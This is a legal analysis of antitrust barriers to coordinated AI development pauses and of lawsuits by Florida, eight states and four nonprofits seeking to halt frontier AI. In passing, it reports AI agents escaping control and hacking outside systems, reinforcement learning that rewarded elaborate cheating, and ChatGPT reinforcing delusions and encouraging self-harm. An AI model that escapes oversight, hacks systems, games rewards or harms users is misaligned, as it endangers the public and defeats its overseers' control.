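Under the rule of reason, the companies could at least argue safety as a defense, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) weighs against it. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Amodei's case for coordination, that competition pushes developers to move faster than is safe, closely resembles the argument the Court rejected.

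A narrower agreement would be easier to defend if it set common security requirements for training and let each developer train as fast as it liked once it met them. The developers could argue that the requirements make their products more trustworthy and leave competition intact, which they could not argue for an agreement that nobody may train a better model before June.

Experts disagree about how far antitrust law allows developers to cooperate on slowing AI. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists, quoted anonymously, whether such cooperation needs special protection. The most common answer was that it needs official guidance but no exemption. One respondent thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another argued that agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety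 at all, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it.

A third respondent noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards on the pretext of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel conduit (piping for electrical cables) had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as petitioning protected from antitrust liability.

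### Three kinds of legal shelter

The plaintiffs maintain that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. A waiver, an exemption or an order would each change the case, but to different degrees.

A business review letter is the easiest to get. Companies describe a plan in writing, and the Justice Department's antitrust division states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. (The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, offers similar advisory opinions.) The division reviews only proposed conduct, so developers would have to ask before they start, with a plan specific enough to assess. Even after a favourable letter, the division can change its mind, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

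A statutory exemption can also block private suits, but it normally requires an act of Congress. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is already law, comes close to the waiver Amodei wanted. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. An administration could use it for a pause only if it regarded slower AI development as contributing to national defence.

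A government order gives companies the strongest protection from antitrust liability, because companies that separately obey a binding rule do not need an agreement. Government encouragement is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. A state government can also protect private conduct, but only if it clearly states its policy and actively supervises the conduct.

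Federal officials showed little interest in helping. The companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" is business slang for building defences against new competitors. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and permission to agree on limits. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

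Critics of big business were also hostile to the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a cap on progress would benefit whichever companies are ahead when it takes effect. But the companies may need less than they asked for. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests.

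### Why a conditional pause can hold

An invented example shows why developers want an agreement. Two companies, A and B, each decide every month whether to pause or race. The table lists A's monthly payoff first, then B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B both do better if both pause than if both race. But if A promises to pause whatever B does, B earns 5 by racing and only 3 by pausing, so B races. A then gets 0, when it could have had 1 by racing too. A expects this, so it does not pause.

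Now suppose that each company promises to pause for as long as the other does. At the end of each month, there is a 90% chance that the danger remains and the pause is still needed, so the danger lasts ten months on average. If both companies keep their word, each expects 3 × 10 = 30. A company that cheats gets 5 a month until the other finds out and resumes, and 1 a month after that. If discovery takes *k* months, the cheat expects 50 − 40 × 0.9^*k*, and the company it deceives expects 10 × 0.9^*k*.

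| Months until discovery | Cheat's expected total | Deceived company's expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 38.7 | 2.8 |

A company gains more by cheating than the total of 30 it would get by keeping the promise only if the cheating stays secret for at least seven months. Quick detection therefore deters cheating, and it also makes the promise less risky to give. Two companies that race from the start expect 10 each. If A can catch B within a month, A gets 9 at worst by trusting B, compared with the 10 it expects from racing.

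The result depends on the companies not knowing when the pause will end. If both knew it would end on June 30, neither would have a reason to keep its word in June, and expecting the other to cheat in June would weaken each company's reason to keep its word in May. Tying resumption to the danger avoids this problem better than setting a calendar date. The example also leaves out a third developer that promised nothing and races throughout, which may be the biggest difficulty in practice.

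The example requires verification that real developers mostly lack. OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days late, and a rival would have had no reliable way to find out sooner. Verification also creates a legal risk, because competitors that inspect one another's training plans learn things that make collusion easier.

As the example shows, a developer can lawfully pause on its own, but the pause is hard to sustain. A conditional promise would sustain it, but that is the kind of promise a court would call an agreement.

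### Four designs for coordinated pausing

Three years before the lawsuit, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, which pause related work. The developers study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. The scheme differs from a company's own safety framework because a test result at any one company can trigger it.

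The scheme has four versions. The last column of the table applies the antitrust rules above to each.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each company really decides alone |
| Collective agreement | It promised the other developers | High |
| Shared auditor | It promised to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Lower for information sharing, still substantial for the promise |
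| Legal requirement | The law obliges it to test and pause | Little or none |

The shared auditor is the most interesting version because it provides verification without requiring rivals to reveal their secrets to one another. It still leaves a legal problem, because courts can find a conspiracy among competitors that deal only with a common intermediary if each joins on the understanding that the others will. Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law as an obstacle that developers would have to overcome.

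The legal requirement solves both problems domestically because it replaces the agreement and is enforced by the government. Foreign developers could still continue their work unless their governments adopted similar rules or signed a treaty.

### The November and December proposals

On November 30, after the lawsuit was filed, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

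This resembles the collective agreement in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with a capability level as the trigger. Its legal position would depend heavily on who judges the safeguards. Competitors who decide together whether one of them may proceed are deciding whether a rival may improve its product. Review by an independent body using published criteria would look much more like a safety standard.

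Such limits also require a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in fragments called tokens. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would set a perplexity below which no model may go without further safeguards. Such a limit is attractive because engineers can measure perplexity with little extra computation during training, before anyone has turned the model into a product. It would also resolve the objection that a ban on training "dangerous" models is too vague to enforce.

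On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which does not train a model to predict text. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to keep making the model more capable.

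This last objection is serious. A perplexity limit could shift effort into reinforcement learning, which OpenAI stopped in August because it had been rewarding elaborate cheating. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds human ability, because even small language models predict text better than people do. It might still work as one trigger among several, alongside tests of a finished model's abilities.

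Kaplan's reply also matters for the antitrust case, because two defendants were now discussing in public, with data, how to measure a limit on their own progress. Their lawyers can call this a technical debate about safety, but the plaintiffs will presumably see it as rivals negotiating the terms of a cap.

Six countries and ten companies signed the much milder Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so nothing in it obliges anyone to stop. That also makes it fairly safe under antitrust law, since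 each company remains free to decide how to respond to an alert. The alerts could still be useful, because Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing depends on developers telling one another about danger.

### Older promises: the OpenAI Charter and the Microsoft contract

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

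A rival could not easily enforce this promise, because OpenAI judges which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are to building AGI. The Charter also leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival has no contract until OpenAI signs one. The board of the OpenAI Foundation could insist on the promise. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act if the foundation betrays its charitable purpose, but they would have to argue that this purpose requires OpenAI to help a particular competitor. Carrying out the promise would also raise an antitrust problem. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2018, but today an agreement to stop competing with Anthropic or Google would need one of the shelters described above.

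OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, includes terms for when OpenAI reaches AGI, but these mostly change who gets money and technology, and they never require training to stop. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover that technology. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), the companies' announcement of revised terms, requires an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although that access would expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

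One term does restrict development. The announcement says that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it previously could not. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI is declared, its models are subject to limits on computing power. A private contract between two competitors can therefore restrict how large a model one of them trains, in units that engineers can measure. Only OpenAI could enforce the limits, by suing Microsoft, and the two companies can change them whenever they both wish, as they did with the earlier terms in 2025.

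Outsiders can challenge such a contract in court even though they can't enforce it. In the *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), filed eleven months before *Buist* in the same federal district, ChatGPT subscribers allege that a secretive agreement let Microsoft restrain OpenAI, its competitor, and so inflated the price of ChatGPT. They say ChatGPT's price per token reached 100 to 200 times that of rivals during a price war in February 2025. Their theory of harm is more conventional than the one in *Buist* because it rests on a price customers have already paid.

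## Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, filed a motion for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on September 28, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. He wants the company to stop developing new models without independent guardrails while the court decides a lawsuit he brought in June. Ten days before he filed the motion, the *Buist* plaintiffs had asked a federal court to forbid a joint slowdown.

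### The June lawsuit

Florida sued five OpenAI entities, and Sam Altman personally, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got minors addicted. The complaint has ten counts, all under Florida law. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, five on negligence, defective design, failure to warn and misrepresentation, and one on public nuisance.

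The two sides spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case, with OpenAI arguing for federal court. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous". *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on September 10 that a federal judge had returned the case to state court. Florida filed its motion less than three weeks later. The ruling helped Florida because a Highlands County judge applies the state's own test for injunctions, which is easier for governments to meet than the federal test in *Winter*. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides Florida's claims.

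### The orders Florida wants

According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida asked for six orders. Only the first concerns developing models, with the other five covering a service that is already running.

| Order sought in September | What Florida had asked for in June |
| --- | --- |
| No new models without independent guardrails | No such order, though it objected to inadequate safety testing |
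| No use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida | No such order, though it objected to missing age checks |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | The same, in detail |
| No misleading claims about safety, reliability and accuracy | Much the same |
| No human-like manner, including first-person language | No separate order, though it called this manner deceptive |
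| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | No separate order, though it objected to features that promote compulsive use |

Local reporting focused on the existing ChatGPT service. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, described a request to restrict how OpenAI operates ChatGPT in Florida. Calling the request an "emergency" order was a common mistake that day. Florida sought a temporary injunction, which normally requires notice and a hearing, whereas judges can grant emergency orders without hearing the other side.

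OpenAI can object on procedural grounds that the September request differs from the June one. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction should grant the same kind of relief as the final judgment could. A Florida judge need not follow that federal ruling but may well find its reasoning persuasive. Florida can reply that it listed "without adequate safety testing" among OpenAI's unfair practices and asked the court to forbid all of them. It can also ask to amend the complaint, which it wrote before the Hugging Face breach.

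### What consumer law can reach

The trade practices act forbids deceptive acts, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It also forbids unfair practices, such as immoral or substantially harmful ones that offend public policy. The state can seek an injunction and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

This suits the order on safety claims, because OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and a court can compare that claim with what the chatbot told teenagers. The order on human-like manner is harder to justify. Florida treats ChatGPT's use of "I" as a false claim to human characteristics, but most adult users know that a machine is answering. Children may not know this, so the argument better supports keeping minors off ChatGPT.

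The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires an online service that knows it is dealing with a child under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Florida sues under state law rather than this act, arguing that violating the act is an unfair practice under state law. It says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

Of Florida's requests, the bar on new models fits the trade practices act worst. The act applies to "trade or commerce", defined as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services, and a company training an unreleased model has not yet offered it to anyone. However, a separate clause lets the court place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities, and Florida could use it to argue for limits on ChatGPT's next model. Florida would have more trouble applying the clause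 to a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and such a model was mainly responsible for the July breach.

Florida asks only for damages on its five negligence counts, so those counts do not support the injunction. OpenAI is likely to defend itself as it has in a private suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

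### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the public, such as the use of a road or clean water. A private injury is not a public nuisance, even if many people suffer it. The remedy is abatement, an order to end the interference. Florida argues in the motion that OpenAI is "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which excerpts an Ars Technica report.

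State governments have tried for decades to use public nuisance law against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a verdict against makers of lead paint. It held that a public nuisance requires interference with a public right and that the defendant must control the product when the harm occurs. A paint maker no longer has that control once the paint is on someone's wall. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. But in 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

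Control is easier to show against OpenAI than against a paint maker, because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI operates or rents, and the company can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight for every user. Interference with a public right is harder to show, because a user's suicide, though terrible, is a private injury and does not interfere with a right that everyone shares. An agent that broke into a water utility would come much closer to doing so. Nuisance doctrine therefore suits the rogue agents in the September motion better than the harmful conversations in the June complaint, although Florida based its nuisance claim on the conversations.

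A Florida precedent, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), is especially awkward for the state. Miami-Dade County wanted the court to make gun makers redesign their weapons, partly on a nuisance theory. The appeals court refused because it saw the request as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts, when that was the legislature's job. OpenAI could likewise argue that the legislature, not a judge, should set safety rules for AI training. Uthmeier can answer that the legislature expressly authorized the attorney general to sue over nuisances. But the statute he cites for that power, section 60.05, refers to a definition that mostly describes buildings and other places, so he may also need to rely on the broader common law.

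### The injunction test, applied to new models

Florida's courts grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff shows that it is substantially likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

Florida will probably struggle to show that it is likely to win. The consumer statute mainly covers dealings with consumers, and nuisance law mainly covers interference that is already happening. Courts sometimes stop a nuisance before it starts, but they usually require near certainty that it will occur.

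Florida should find it easier to show irreparable harm in state court than it would in federal court. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court presumed such harm because a government was using its police power, the general power to protect public health and safety. The presumption helps most when the state is enforcing a specific rule, such as a parental consent requirement. No Florida statute forbids training a model without outside approval, so a careful judge might demand evidence of harm before granting the first order.

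Florida's motion cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's entry into an Australian health statistics portal. It also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Yet Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, note that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm. Florida wrote that "only by the grace of the Almighty" had no OpenAI agent compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid, which concedes that no such catastrophe has happened. A judge would have to decide how many such incidents make a disaster likely, and no earlier case offers much guidance.

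Damages would plainly be inadequate for deaths or a failed power grid.

Whether an injunction would serve the public interest depends on what would happen if only OpenAI had to stop. Floridians would face less risk from OpenAI's agents but would still face risk from those of Anthropic and other companies, and some of OpenAI's customers and researchers would presumably move to those companies. Florida has a much easier case on children's data, because an order would protect the children concerned whatever other developers did.

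### Using OpenAI's own calls for a slowdown

Florida wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Florida quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, as seeing "a meaningful risk" that fast progress leads to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It also cited OpenAI's essay *An Alien Mind* and an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies, which both call for enforced slowdowns if necessary.

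OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company would work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

His reply is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statements. A developer can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody and still oppose one that binds only itself, because rivals would keep going. But the reply is weaker than it first appears, because Altman had said in August that OpenAI would act unilaterally until the field coordinated, and the company had just paused training on its own. An order making such a pause binding would disadvantage it little more than the pause itself did. OpenAI could also consent to an order without the antitrust risk of a pact with rivals, since its agreement would be with a state.

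The statements show that OpenAI knew of the danger, which weakens any claim that the state is exaggerating, but Florida needs more evidence than this. They don't show that OpenAI broke a Florida law, and a "meaningful" risk may be far from likely. OpenAI's point about the industry is not a legal defence, because a company that breaks the law cannot avoid an injunction by pointing out that its competitors do the same. A judge may still consider those competitors when weighing the public interest.

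### Whether a Florida court can govern training elsewhere

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and its companies are registered in Delaware. A court can still order a party under its authority to do or stop doing something in another state, because the order binds the party wherever it acts. The first question is whether the Florida court has authority over OpenAI for this particular claim.

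A claim against a company based elsewhere must arise from or relate to what the company does in the state. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), when it barred people from other states from suing in California over a drug they had neither bought nor taken there. Florida easily meets the rule for ChatGPT, which has millions of users in the state. The rule is harder to meet for the training of a model that no Floridian has used. The state would have to argue that current training produces future versions of ChatGPT, or that an escaped agent can harm Floridians from anywhere.

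The Constitution also limits how far one state may regulate conduct in another. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company to change conduct that is lawful elsewhere. If California permits a training run, OpenAI can argue that Florida may not forbid it. In June, Florida asked only for an end to unlawful practices "in the State of Florida".

A narrower order would avoid much of this trouble. Florida could ask the court to forbid OpenAI from offering in Florida any new model trained without independent guardrails. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raise them. OpenAI could still train such models, and could withdraw from Florida if it preferred. The order would put commercial pressure on the company but would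 not cover models used only inside OpenAI.

A ban on training would also be hard to enforce. The judge could fine OpenAI for contempt, and the state could collect from the company's earnings in Florida. But other states are only required to honour final judgments, so a California court could decline to enforce a temporary order. Florida would also need inspections or regular sworn reports to detect a breach.

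### Who would approve the guardrails

Florida wants OpenAI barred from developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails". Press accounts of the motion do not identify the third party or the standard it would apply. No public body in the United States licenses AI training, and the organisations that have examined OpenAI's systems, such as METR and Redwood Research, depend on the company for access. OpenAI could choose a lenient reviewer, or Florida could reject every reviewer the company proposed.

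The rest of the phrase is almost as unclear. "Guardrail" could mean a filter on what ChatGPT tells a teenager or a barrier that keeps an agent off the internet. A "new" model could be one trained from scratch or an existing one after another week of reinforcement learning. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, so OpenAI's engineers would need to know what these terms cover before starting the next training run.

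Courts do enjoin OpenAI when the forbidden act is clear. Judge Eumi Lee, who refused the music publishers' vague request in *Concord*, barred the company in February 2026 from using the name "cameo" for features of its Sora video generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). That order is clear because anyone can see whether a product carries a name. Florida could make the order it seeks nearly as clear by naming an evaluator, the tests a model has to pass and the amount of computation that counts as a new training run. It could also ask the judge to appoint a neutral expert to settle disputes.

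### Whether the voluntary pause removes the urgency

OpenAI's training was already on hold when Florida filed. The company could have argued that there was nothing to stop.

US courts distrust this argument because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case ends. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the Supreme Court held that stopping does not by itself end a case, though the plaintiff must still show a real danger that the conduct will recur. In this case, OpenAI resumed three days after the filing, and a judge who had refused the injunction because of the pause would not have learned until October 23 that the pause had ended.

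The restart could help OpenAI's case as well as Florida's. OpenAI resumed with internet access blocked and known gaps closed, so it could argue that the escapes cited in the motion had become less likely. The pause is best read as evidence that OpenAI considered the danger serious enough to stop work, and the new safeguards as evidence that the danger has since fallen. An outside examiner could investigate for the court how far it has fallen.

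By early December, news outlets had not reported a written response from OpenAI, a hearing or a ruling on the motion, though any of these could have happened in a county court without attracting national coverage. The motion had not visibly constrained OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

### The October suits by eight states

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported that they accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Their main allegation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks.

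All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the group with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. (The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) also lists Pennsylvania as suing OpenAI, but the complaint it links to concerns Character.AI, a different chatbot company.)

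The states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, protect users better, and pay civil penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that in some of the suits, the states also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. Although the case is about teenagers and chatbots, state attorneys general had also been following the rogue agents. In August, fifteen of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

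The demand is narrower than Florida's because it covers only self-improving models, but its condition for resuming work is much stricter. An evaluator can check whether a sandbox blocks internet access, but researchers have no accepted way to show that a model shares human values, and they don't agree on whose values should count. Taken literally, the condition could make a suspension permanent. The demand would also require defining "self-improving" at a company whose models already write much of the code for their successors.

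OpenAI gave these states the same answer it had given Florida, that policy should cover the whole industry. The eight additional suits do not address that objection, because OpenAI is the defendant in all of them. But if several courts imposed different conditions on training, OpenAI would in practice have to meet the strictest ones, since it cannot train a separate frontier model for each state.

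## The nonprofits' suit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued five frontier developers in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, to stop them from building more capable AI. Suing several developers at once partly answers OpenAI's earlier objection to Florida that limits on AI should bind the whole industry. An order against all five would also avoid the antitrust problem of a voluntary pact.

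Four nonprofits filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*: Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the foundation that controls it, and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

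### What the plaintiffs want forbidden

The plaintiffs want two prohibitions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026):

- The defendants may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the day of the filing.
- The defendants may not use AI systems to conduct or direct, autonomously, research and development of more capable systems.

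The first prohibition would allow a new model that was cheaper to run or harder to misuse if it was no more capable than the old one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could keep running. Other outlets made the request sound broader. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as a bar on developing or deploying new AI models.

As reported, neither prohibition includes a condition for lifting it. Florida would let OpenAI resume once a third party had approved its guardrails, but these developers would have to return to court and show that circumstances had changed.

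The complaint calls five practices unlawful, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build stronger successors
2. developing AGI or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

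The prohibitions don't match these practices very well. The order would leave existing systems running even though they have already hacked and escaped, but it would forbid a stronger system that had never attacked anyone. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) refers to advanced systems "that proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", which is also narrower than what the order would forbid. Judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the unlawful conduct, so the defendants could propose something milder, such as a ban on training agents with open internet access. The plaintiffs' best reply is that capability causes the trouble, because a stronger agent will find gaps that a weaker one missed.

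### How the Unfair Competition Law works

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each adjective is a separate ground for suing. The 63-page complaint uses "unlawful" and "unfair", according to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue a business for breaking some other law. Courts call this "borrowing" the other law, which can be civil or criminal and need not itself allow private suits. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), for example, the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff borrow a section of the Penal Code to sue supermarkets for selling cigarettes to children.

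The nonprofits therefore need to show that each practice breaks some law. This looks easiest for hacking, since California makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer without permission, though the developers will answer that none of their staff knew what the agents were doing. No statute forbids developing AGI, so there the plaintiffs will probably need their other argument, that the defendants' conduct is a public nuisance. Florida relies on the same doctrine. California's nuisance statute covers anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. The claims that ABC News summarised, of endangering public health and interfering with the use of computer systems, closely follow that wording.

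Borrowing has a practical advantage here. A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must show a special injury, different in kind from what everybody else suffers. Under the Unfair Competition Law the nonprofits can argue that they only need to show an economic loss. (The defendants may reply that whoever borrows the nuisance law has to take its limits too.)

The "unfair" branch can cover conduct that no other law forbids, but California's appeals courts disagree about the test in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others require the plaintiff to point to a public policy stated in a constitution, statute or regulation. The second test is harder for the nonprofits to meet because California's most relevant statute, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk but does not require them to stop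 development.

The defendants will want to argue that SB 53 protects them. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. It would be hard to read SB 53 as giving that permission, since requiring developers to publish a safety framework does not permit them to train whatever the framework describes.

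Private plaintiffs who win can get an injunction and restitution (the return of money or property that the defendant took), but not damages. Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties. The law is very broad and usually does not require proof that the defendant meant to do wrong, and courts have treated the limited remedies as a balance to that breadth. The nonprofits have no payments to recover from the developers, so an injunction is the only remedy that makes sense for them. A judge would decide the case without a jury.

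### Staff time as lost property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused it by threatening thousands of small businesses over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which restricts private suits to people and organisations that have lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition. The loss can be tiny, but it has to be economic, so a well-founded fear of extinction doesn't qualify.

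The nonprofits answer that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the defendants' models. EconoTimes reports that the complaint makes this claim for Irreplaceable Education Fund in particular.

The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and dealing with regulators. The lower courts ruled for Aetna, but the Supreme Court reversed because staff time has economic value and the association could not use those hours for other work.

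Under the court's conditions, the organisation must have spent the resources "in furtherance of a bona fide, preexisting mission" and in response to a practice that threatened that mission. Resources spent on the lawsuit, or on preparing it, don't count.

The Alliance for Secure AI can easily show that its mission was threatened, but it may struggle to show that it diverted resources, since working on AI risk is its purpose. The *Aetna* decision helps it, because advising doctors was also the association's normal work. Public Citizen campaigns on issues from drug prices to trade, so the time it spent on rogue agents more obviously displaced other work, but it has to explain how those agents threatened its mission. The suit can go ahead if one of the four succeeds on both points.

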